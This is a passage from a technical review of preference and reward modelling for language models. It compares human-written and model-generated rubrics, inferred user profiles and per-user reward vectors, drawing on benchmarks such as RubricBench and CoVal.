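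The researchers also checked the labels differently. For criteria and scenarios, they reviewed 100 examples of each and agreed with at least 95% of the labels. For profiles, GPT-4 Turbo chose the preferred answers while playing the user, and the researchers dropped profiles for which fewer than 80% of its choices stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. This filter could still leave considerable noise. When GPT-4 Turbo later scored the answers one at a time, its scores matched only 73.8% of its own profile labels.

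The drop in performance from criteria to scenarios is more informative, because the two share the same prompts, answers and labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each scenario to imply its criterion without stating it, so the judge has to work out the criterion as well as apply it. The drop therefore supports the claim that specific contexts make prediction easier. But the models always received the correct context, so these results measure only prediction error and cannot show whether criteria are harder to infer than scenarios. *RubricBench* (2026) deliberately gives judges human-written rubrics in the same way, to separate mistakes in judging from mistakes in choosing the rubric.

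Specific rubrics also worked better when people wrote them. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had LLM judges choose between good and bad answers to health questions. The judges received no rubric, five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared across many questions, or criteria that physicians had written for each question. They were most accurate with the question-specific criteria. They often decided that both answers satisfied the broader criteria, which produced many ties.

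The comparison favours specific criteria, though. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a language model wrote the bad ones by following rubrics for unrelated questions. A bad answer could therefore be accurate and well written but address the wrong concerns, and a question-specific rubric is particularly good at detecting that flaw.

### Detailed contexts can still be incomplete

A long list of criteria may not settle which answer is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one option and uses at most 12 words. If the rubric rewards all four features but doesn't weight them, either answer could win. With weights of 0.35 for each of A's strengths and 0.15 for each of B's, A wins 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights reverses the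 result. Adding a short context, that the user is late for a lecture, might be more useful than adding five more criteria.

People also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Pan and colleagues used the individual ratings in MultiPref to predict annotators' overall choices, counting an answer as the winner if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used an annotator's own ratings, the prediction contradicted that annotator's choice only 0.6% of the time. Using the average ratings of other annotators for the same comparisons raised this to 28.8%. Much of the disagreement remained even when the criterion was stated, because annotators applied it differently. The 98.5% accuracy on synthetic data, where the answers were written to fit the criteria, is therefore probably much higher than a team should expect with real annotators.

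Sometimes a fairly broad context captures most of the differences between people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model describe each rater's values from their past ratings, then measured how much the description helped predict their other ratings. The descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in those past ratings. Demographic details helped little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

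The researchers then replaced the individual descriptions with a few shared ones. On the opinion survey and a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, eight shared profiles worked about as well as giving everyone their own, and two kept more than half of the useful information. Shared profiles were less effective for hate speech and moral judgments. The right level of detail depends on the task, and a team can find it by increasing the number of profiles until predictions stop improving. It is less clear how well this applies to chatbot answers, because the study's dataset of chat preferences was too small for reliable comparisons.

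### What the bound does not establish

The bound does not show that splitting the problem reduces error. It equals the ordinary reward model's error when there is no context, but with context it limits the error of a different system, whose two parts could have a combined error higher or lower than the ordinary model's. A team has to compare the two systems on real preferences to find out which has less error.

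The bound can also be loose when context does not matter. Suppose beginners and experts both prefer A by 2 points and the model predicts this correctly, but it estimates the probabilities of the two groups as 0.5 each instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Its average is still exactly right, but the formula gives an inference error of $2 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. A team that used the bound to decide where to collect context could waste effort on prompts like this.

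It also uses expected utility, the average strength of preference across contexts, as the target. In the earlier example, A wins on average and most users prefer it. If experts preferred B by 6 points instead of 3, the average would become −0.4 and B would win, even though 70% of users still preferred A. Expected utility would therefore be the wrong target for a team that wanted to follow the majority to measure its error against.

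Later theory gives some support to averaging. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) looks at groups of users, each group with its own reward function. If 10 were added to all of one group's scores, they would fit its choices equally well, but the addition could change the ranking given by a rule such as maximising the score of the worst-off group. The researchers prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem, and they consider the plain average the natural choice. But they regard how to combine preferences as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

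They also prove that nobody can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. The beginner and expert example shows why. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 63% of the pooled comparisons when experts prefer B by 3 points, and 62% when they prefer it by 6. The answer with the higher average reward changes from A to B, but the pooled choices barely change. If the labels record who is an expert, the share of experts' comparisons that A wins falls from about 5% to 0.2%. Telling the two cases apart would still take hundreds of comparisons, but the labelled comparisons at least contain the information needed.

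Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce users' average utility. They assume that every answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that each user makes one anonymous comparison. If users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, then for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility, however many users take part. This is a worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

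These results strengthen the case for recording context, but only if the context captures what people disagree about. If some beginners want a worked example and others want a one-line answer, pooling all beginners' choices recreates the original problem. More data may not remove this part of the prediction error. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the scores, which makes better use of the data but requires more training and storage for each added type.

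Theory that favours very specific contexts tends to assume that the system can find the right ones. In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove that for any fixed list of criteria, there is a possible reward that no weighted sum of those criteria can track. They use this to argue for generating new criteria for each prompt, but the theorem does not show that real human preferences resemble this worst case. Their other main theorem compares a model that uses some irrelevant criteria with one that uses only relevant ones, so it assumes that the relevant criteria have been identified correctly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly argues for splitting broad criteria into finer, non-overlapping ones, using a bound that relies on each criterion having a "positive edge".

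*EvoLM* (2026) deals with inference more directly by treating the rubric as an unobserved cause of the recorded preference. It rewards a rubric generator when a judge using the generated rubric picks the answer the annotator preferred. This method needs no context labels, but a rubric can predict the preferred answer without matching the annotator's reasons.

### Whether contexts are cheaper to label

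The hypothesis that annotators should spend some of their time recording context assumes that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers. This is probably true, but describing a context still takes more work than comparing two answers, because the annotator has to choose from many possibilities and write one down instead of picking one of two. The extra work is worthwhile if the same description helps with many comparisons.

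Pitis and colleagues find some support for this in their profile experiments, where a profile inferred from 32 choices predicted preferences almost as well as the original profile (76.2% versus 80.3%). The user was simulated, however, so we can infer little from this about how long a person would take to provide equivalent information.

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea by adding a written reason to each preference pair. On one dataset, a model trained with reasons on 3,000 pairs beat its starting version about 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A model trained without reasons needed 9,000 pairs to reach the same rate. General reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, helped the model learn faster than detailed ones, perhaps because they apply to more examples. This favours broader contexts, at least early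 in training.

When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched their pairs, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. A team that collects careless context labels could therefore end up with a worse model than a team that collects none.

But a language model wrote the reasons, so the threefold reduction is in preference pairs, not in annotators' time. The model also wrote them to explain choices already made, whereas a context has to be available before the choice. The paper's theoretical argument similarly assumes that the reason nearly determines which answer won and contains little other information, which is close to the extreme where the context names the answer. It also compares models that predict the preference with and without being given the reason, and doesn't account for having to infer the reason.

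Research on robots suggests that a small amount of extra information can be enough to improve a reward model. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), reasons for only 25% of the preference pairs still helped a simulated robot's reward model in unfamiliar situations. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) found that asking simulated users which features mattered, as well as which example they preferred, produced accurate rewards from fewer examples.

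*Context Matters* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by assuming that a person's underlying preference stays the same while the context changes how much each feature matters. For example, someone always wants a robot to be safe, but its distance from the stove matters more when the stove is hot. With simulated users, this approach needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives. The same assumption might suit a user who always wants accurate answers but cares more about brevity at work, though it would not suit the two pizza students if they wanted entirely different content.

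Very specific contexts are expensive when experts have to write them. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts the general criterion "include all relevant clinical facts" with one that asks for guidance on acetaminophen dosage for a 50 kg user. The specific criterion leaves the judge less to interpret, but an expert has to write a new one for every example.

Counting the prompts a context applies to is one way to estimate how reusable it is. *PReMISE* (2026) does this for automatically written rubrics. With one method, the average criterion applied to 3% of prompts, while the paper's own method produced criteria that applied to 58% and still distinguished between subject areas. If both kinds of criterion take the same time to write, time spent on the broader kind covers about 19 times as many prompts, although a broader criterion may settle fewer of the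 comparisons it applies to.

Collecting more labels in the same few contexts also has limits. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the error in predicting new people's preferences. If the number of raters is fixed, part of this bound remains however many examples each rater provides. When the context is a person's profile, a team with a fixed budget may therefore do better by recruiting more raters than by collecting more comparisons from the same ones.

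## Writing or generating criteria for each prompt

A judge predicts preferences most accurately when it receives the criterion that decides the comparison, but a person or a language model has to supply that criterion for each new prompt. People can write criteria based on what they know and value. A language model can generate them far more cheaply, but it usually has only the prompt to work from, which often leaves out what annotators disagree about.

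### Asking the public

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from a chatbot on contested questions, such as whether universal basic income would help the US economy. The prompts were synthetic, and a model wrote the answers to reflect different points of view. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers, then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own. Language models filtered out entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

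OpenAI released two versions of the dataset. CoVal-full keeps all usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even when they conflict. For CoVal-core, a language model, with human review, merged and reworded the criteria and kept up to four highly rated ones per prompt that a single answer could satisfy together. This selection favours the dominant views among the participants.

An answer's CoVal-core score is the share of the criteria it meets. For CoVal-full, each criterion that the answer meets contributes

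$$\bar{r}_k \, n_k^{1/4},$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the criterion's average rating and $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root means that extra raters add little. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes $5 \times 2 = 10$, the same as a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so every criterion that a participant wrote has only one rater. These probably make up more than half of CoVal-full. This seems to matter little in practice, because the two versions put about 90% of pairs of answers in the same order.

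To validate the scores, the researchers had 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 new) rank answers to 140 of the prompts. They compared three answers to each prompt: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet up to three more criteria, and a version rewritten the same number of times just to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. CoVal-full scores matched the raters' combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and CoVal-core scores matched it on 76%.

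Raters often disagreed with one another, which limits how far the success rate could have risen above the observed figure of just over 60%. Hitzig and colleagues show the level of agreement only as a line on a chart, but their other results allow a rough estimate. If a share $p$ of raters sides with the majority on each pair, scores that match the majority 75% of the time will match a single rater with probability $0.75p + 0.25(1-p)$. For this to equal 61%, $p$ must be 0.72, so two random raters would agree $0.72^2 + 0.28^2$, or about 60%, of the time. The scores would then predict a person's choice about as well as another person's choice would, and even a perfect guide to majority opinion would be right only 72% of the time. The estimate ignores that some pairs divide people more than others, but it suggests that the criteria are more useful than they appear from the success rate alone.

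The 75% figure may be too high for ordinary answers, because the researchers rewrote one of the three answers to meet the criteria. On the original answers, the scores matched the crowd's ordering on only 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core, even though the same people supplied both the rankings and the criteria. The two sets of answers were quite different, so this comparison is rough.

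### What criteria reveal that rankings do not

Criteria can show that people want things that are hard to combine. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection, but also keep a neutral tone and not scold the user. Rankings alone could show a developer that people liked one refusal more than another, but not that they were weighing these two aims.

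Criteria can also help explain why one model does better than another. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking met all four CoVal-core criteria, while GPT-5-Chat missed two: encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, and providing conversation starters with a short script. If a developer thinks a chatbot should not urge unconditional love on every parent, they can delete that criterion and see that GPT-5-Thinking still leads three to two. With only a ranking, they would have to guess whether people had responded to the script, the tone or the length.

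Participants rated and wrote criteria after ranking the answers, so some criteria may be rationalisations like those in Wu's experiment with swapped answers. But the criteria also predicted new people's choices about new answers, which is some evidence that they are not just rationalisations.

The criteria mostly record the participants' values rather than the user's circumstances. The parent never says what the family believes, but one criterion requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, which might contradict the beliefs the parent wants to explain. GPT-5-Thinking asked about the family's beliefs and offered wording for both affirming and traditional families, but none of the four criteria rewarded it for asking. The prompts were synthetic, so there was no real parent whose beliefs the participants could have learned.

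### Criteria generated from the prompt

*RubricBench* tests how well models can write criteria for themselves. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

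Each judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The judge stayed the same, so differences in accuracy reflect the rubric.

| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Gap between rubrics | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
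| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, and another 22 to 28 points better with a human-written one. The judges could therefore apply good criteria fairly well but could not write them themselves.

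Using more computation to generate rubrics did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics also made little difference. With only two human criteria per prompt, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%.

A more elaborate method from October 2026 has not closed the gap either. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then added criteria for flaws the rubric had missed, and the method removed misleading criteria. The resulting rubrics picked the preferred answer in 59.8% of RubricBench pairs, counting only pairs with a clear difference in scores. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of the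 examples, but human rubrics work well on the same ones.

Clearer wording may not be enough to bring LLM judges closer to human judgments. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric for judging summaries made LLM judges agree more with one another, but no more with human annotators.

In *RubricBench*, five generation methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is probably too harsh. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, about 40% of generated criteria did not fully match any criterion in the software maintainers' rubrics, but experts often agreed with the extra criteria when they saw them. The generated rubrics also covered 90.9% of the maintainers' criteria. However, the models that wrote them had much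 more than a prompt to work from, because they had researched each task and received writing principles that experts had reviewed.

A missing criterion can reverse a judge's verdict. One user in *RubricBench* asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to the MongoDB format in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say so and to state which cases it covers. The generated rubric instead follows the literal wording of the request and adds requirements, such as a specific software library. The judge therefore prefers a partial converter that is presented as complete over an answer that states its limits.

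Another user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years, but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The generated rubric only checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. This mistake is particularly harmful for context-aware modelling, because a chatbot trained on such judgments would learn to guess the missing context instead of asking for it.

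### Why generated criteria help on one benchmark and hurt on another

On other benchmarks, judges often do worse with generated rubrics than with none. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen3-8B used its own rubrics, its accuracy fell from 57.04% to 50.63% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and from 82.39% to 78.01% on the original RewardBench. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 and lost 1.7 on RewardBench. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a larger fall for GPT-4o on another benchmark, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

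Much of the difference comes from how *RubricBench* selected its pairs. It kept a pair only if the prompt was complex, the worse answer looked better on the surface, or the reasoning contained flaws that the final answer could hide. An answer could look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. A judge that favours long, polished answers will therefore often be wrong, which probably explains why two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Even a mediocre rubric can help such a judge by focusing it on what the user asked for. On a benchmark without this selection, the judge's overall impression is more often right, and a mediocre rubric can override it.

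The judge's prompt also affects accuracy. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) repeated the RubricBench comparison with five judges. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1%, compared with 40.2% in the original paper. The original prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning, while the new one told the judge to reason first and ignore length. With the new prompt, generating a rubric lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 51.8%. Across the five judges, average accuracy was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-generated one. Generated rubrics may therefore have little benefit, even on RubricBench, if the judge already has sensible instructions.

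The effect also depends on the task. Yue and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B rubrics from Rubric-RM-8B, which is trained to write rubrics, and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column shows results with their own method, which gives the judge the same guidance for every prompt in an area.

| Area of RewardBench 2 | No rubric | Rubric-RM-8B rubrics | DeepSeek rubrics | Reusable guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
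| Factuality | 52.2% | 43.1% | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Focus | 74.4% | 76.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Mathematics | 59.0% | 56.6% | 62.7% | 71.5% |
| Precise instructions | 30.0% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.8% |
| Safety | 69.6% | 42.4% | 53.4% | 93.3% |
| Average | 57.0% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 70.5% |

Rubrics helped when the prompt stated precise requirements, which a model can turn into a checklist. They hurt most on safety, where the important criterion may be that the chatbot should refuse, which the prompt will not mention. Safety makes up a fifth of the RewardBench 2 average but only 7% of RubricBench, so the same weakness lowers the RewardBench 2 score more.

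Yue and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures when it used rubrics it had written itself. The most common problems were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). The researchers mainly attribute these problems to the model writing the rubric without seeing the answers, so it cannot know what will distinguish them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators for RubricBench did not see the answers either. They seem to have had a better idea of which requirements mattered to people.

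### Learning criteria from human choices

*Beyond Rubrics* takes some of this knowledge from labelled examples and puts it into reusable guidance. For each area, the researchers recorded how the judge handled 100 cases with known preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given these attempts with the correct choices and wrote several procedures for comparing answers. The method kept the procedures that worked best on the 100 cases, then added more specific principles. With the final guidance, Qwen3-8B scored 70.48% on RewardBench 2.

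Self-generated rubrics use no labels, so the comparison is uneven. The guidance may partly teach the judge how a benchmark's creators chose the correct answers. For example, when the researchers applied guidance from the focus area to factuality questions, accuracy was about a fifth lower than with no guidance. Guidance also brought no significant gain on a set of difficult health questions, except for the strongest judge. A team would therefore need labelled examples of its own users' preferences, but 100 per area may be enough to make a large difference.

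Sun and colleagues used far more labels, and their method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% that the same judge scored with human rubrics. With rubrics it wrote itself, the judge scored 59.0%. In their method, a language model looks at pairs of answers that people have already compared and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. This produces a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. The system then learns which criteria to use for each prompt and how to weight them. Over three rounds, it finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, generates plausible but worse answers to the same prompts, and uses both to propose more criteria.

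For a new prompt, the system selects six criteria from the bank and calculates

$$F(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,y_1,y_2).$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is how relevant criterion $i$ is to the prompt, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is positive if the judge thinks the first answer meets the criterion better. The first answer wins if $F$ is positive. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on each labelled pair, with $F$ in place of the difference between two scores, so the method is in effect a reward model made of readable criteria.

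The method also needs as much data as a reward model. Nobody had to write criteria, but Sun and colleagues used 36,591 human preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, with 5% set aside to check progress. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. To guard against memorisation, they removed examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test data. The system could still have learned the general preferences of the HelpSteer3 annotators, which would help more on RubricBench than elsewhere. On three general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. These benchmarks left less room for improvement, so they don't show how much of the RubricBench gain would carry over to new users.

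Most of the gain came from knowing which criterion mattered. Accuracy on RubricBench fell to 64.3% when the researchers gave the six selected criteria equal weight, but was still 81.5% when they used only the top criterion. The decisive criteria were often not specific to the task, though. Coding prompts make up about a quarter of RubricBench, but the system selected one of the bank's 159 coding criteria only 32 times in the whole test. It still got 83.4% of coding pairs right, presumably by using more general criteria.

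The learned criteria are also about as accurate as the human rubrics without reproducing human judgment. On 27% of pairs, only one of the two led to the correct choice, and each was wrong almost equally often. In one case, a user pasted 29 numbers without explaining them. The human rubric favoured an answer that asked what they were, while the learned criteria favoured a confident calculation. The bank had no criterion for asking about missing context. Like any rubric based on the prompt alone, the selected criteria cannot adapt to who is asking.

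Teams that already have some human rubrics can retrieve relevant ones as examples for generating new ones. For each new health question, Dhole and Agichtein retrieved 20 similar questions for which physicians had written criteria, and gave these to a model as examples. They then scored physicians' answers with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own criteria. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with similar ones. By a measure of text similarity, the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%.

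One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. Without examples, the model mostly wrote general criteria about urgency and transfer to a hospital. When given retrieved examples of human criteria for similar questions, it added practical ones, such as having a trained birth attendant monitor mother and baby. Retrieval also produced more overlapping criteria, which can make one concern count twice. It is likely to help least with unfamiliar requests, which have few similar examples to retrieve.

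### Using generated criteria to improve answers

A rubric that distinguishes good answers from bad ones may still be a poor guide to making good answers better. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* tested this on 105 health questions. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to satisfy every generated criterion, then checked the edited answers against criteria written by physicians. Rubrics from Claude Opus 5 led to a net gain equal to 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. Rubrics from two other models led to no significant gain.

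By contrast, when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met. Generated rubrics may therefore be useful for checking that a new version of a chatbot hasn't become worse, even if they are a poor target for improving it.

Edits that changed whether an answer met a single generated criterion suggest why. Making an answer fail a criterion it had met left the physicians' assessment unchanged about half the time, while making it pass one it had not met left the assessment unchanged 82% to 87% of the time. The generated and human rubrics agreed on the basics, which a strong model already gets right, but agreed much less on what the answers still lacked.

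Weaker models can gain more because they still have the basics to learn. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on health questions with rubrics generated by Rubricon, and the model's score on physicians' criteria rose by 20.5%. GPT-5.1 generated these rubrics using example answers written by physicians as well as the prompts, so the improvement did not come from the prompts alone.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and expect this to be much faster than writing rubrics from scratch. Reviewers should probably look first for missing criteria, including any that depend on who is asking, because a missing criterion is harder to notice than a bad one.

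## Inferring a user's preferences from past choices

A user's earlier choices can show how that person differs from others, which a rubric written from the prompt alone cannot, and a system can apply what it learns to new prompts. It can describe the pattern in a written profile, convert it into numbers for a reward model, or show the choices to a model as examples. Each approach has worked on some simulated users. On real people the gains have been smaller, and personalised models have sometimes done worse than one shared by all users.

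### Writing a profile from choices

Pitis and colleagues tested written profiles on their simulated users, five characters played by GPT-4 Turbo. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to infer each user's profile from between 2 and 32 of that user's choices alone. Their context-aware reward model then used the inferred profile to predict the user's choices on new prompts.

| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 choices | From 32 choices | True profile |
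|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Mean | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

On average, profiles inferred from two choices gave 40% of the improvement that the true profile gave, and profiles inferred from 32 choices gave 85%. Much of this improvement came from users 3 and 4, who usually wanted the opposite of what the model preferred by default. For user 3, reversing the default predictions would have scored 68.7%, slightly more than a profile inferred from eight choices. User 5 was hard to predict even with the true profile.

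The task was easier than it would be with real people. Every pair came from a dataset in which either answer could be preferred, so there was a lot for a profile to explain. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and inferred the profiles, so it only had to recover a short description it had followed itself. Real people don't choose by following a written description, and they often contradict themselves, as in the memory study described earlier.

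A developer with no record of a user's past choices might fill in the profile with demographic details instead. Sorensen and colleagues found that these details are usually poor predictors of an individual's preferences. Suppose 60% of one group prefers answer A and 60% of another, equally large group prefers B. Knowing a user's group raises the best possible accuracy in predicting their answer only from 50% to 60%.

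### Learning a vector for each user

A reward model can also represent each user as a vector, a list of numbers learned from their choices. In a low-rank reward model, everyone shares the same features of an answer, and each user has their own weights for them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_j(x,y)$ is how much of feature $j$ the answer has, and $\lambda_{u,j}$ is how much user $u$ values it. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will pick A 82% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 1.5, it predicts only 25%.

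During training, the system learns the features and the weights together from many users' choices. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data than training a new model. Real systems learn their own features, which may not be as clear as warmth.

Variational preference learning, or VPL, instead trains a second network to produce the user's vector. As *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) explains, the only extra information it needs is which comparisons came from the same annotator. An encoder reads a set of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over vectors $z$. The system samples a vector from it, and the reward model uses that vector to score answers. Training maximises

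$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the user chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $D_u$ is that user's set of comparisons. The first term favours vectors that help predict the choices. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving the distribution $q$ away from a standard normal distribution, and it discourages overfitting. For a new user, the encoder reads a few of their choices and produces a vector without any retraining.

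### Vectors that carry no information

The penalty also creates an easy way to fail. If the encoder outputs the standard distribution for everyone, the penalty falls to zero, and the reward model can ignore the vector and predict average preferences. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that this happens in practice. They tested VPL on simulated users, first with a single prompt about pets, where two types of user disagreed only about dogs and cats. In harder tests, each user chose answers by one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B:

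| Simulated users | Ordinary reward model | VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, two types | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| Varied prompts, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Varied prompts, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, no dimension of VPL's vector varied meaningfully between users for any combination of the two language models and three penalty weights tested. With two types, about 91% of the dimensions varied in the setting shown, but accuracy was about the same as the ordinary model's. A team therefore can't conclude that its vectors are useful just because they differ between users.

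Kim and Kim suggest a simple test, which is to swap the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons and encode them again. A working encoder should produce roughly the opposite vector, while a collapsed one produces the same vector as before. Their method trains the encoder to pass this test and changes how the reward model uses the vector. It prevented collapse in every setting they tried, though the gain was only about one point with two types of user on varied prompts.

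### Showing the model past choices

The simplest approach needs no training for each user. The system finds a few of the user's past comparisons, usually on similar prompts, and puts them in the model's input. The model then uses them to predict the user's next choice or write an answer.

Inferring preferences from past choices requires the model to work out what those choices have in common. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simplified transformer can fail at this for people unlike those in its training data, even with unlimited examples, because choices compress differences in preference strength. If choosing the first answer is coded as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.46 when the first answer leads by 1 point and 0.91 when it leads by 3 points, so tripling the lead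 only about doubles the average. The simplified transformer averages the examples and applies one fixed linear conversion, which can't undo this compression for every possible user.

The researchers propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In their model of decision-making, if $d$ is the first answer's lead, $z$ the coded choice and $t$ the time taken, then

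$$d = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

For leads of 1 and 3, the expected times are 0.23 and 0.15 in the model's units, and the formula recovers both leads exactly.

Including response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for simulated users unlike those in training, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for users similar to those in training. In the test on people, 42 participants chose between pairs of foods and would receive one item at random from the pair they chose. With 16 examples, including response times raised accuracy for new groups of participants from 63.1% to 70.5%.

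The paper's conclusion that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient is too strong, because the proof covers only the simplified transformer, and ordinary logistic regression can recover a user's weights from enough varied choices under the same assumptions. Response times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because people take longer to read long ones. The theory also averages times over several people with the same preferences, whereas a chatbot would usually have a single noisy time for each choice.

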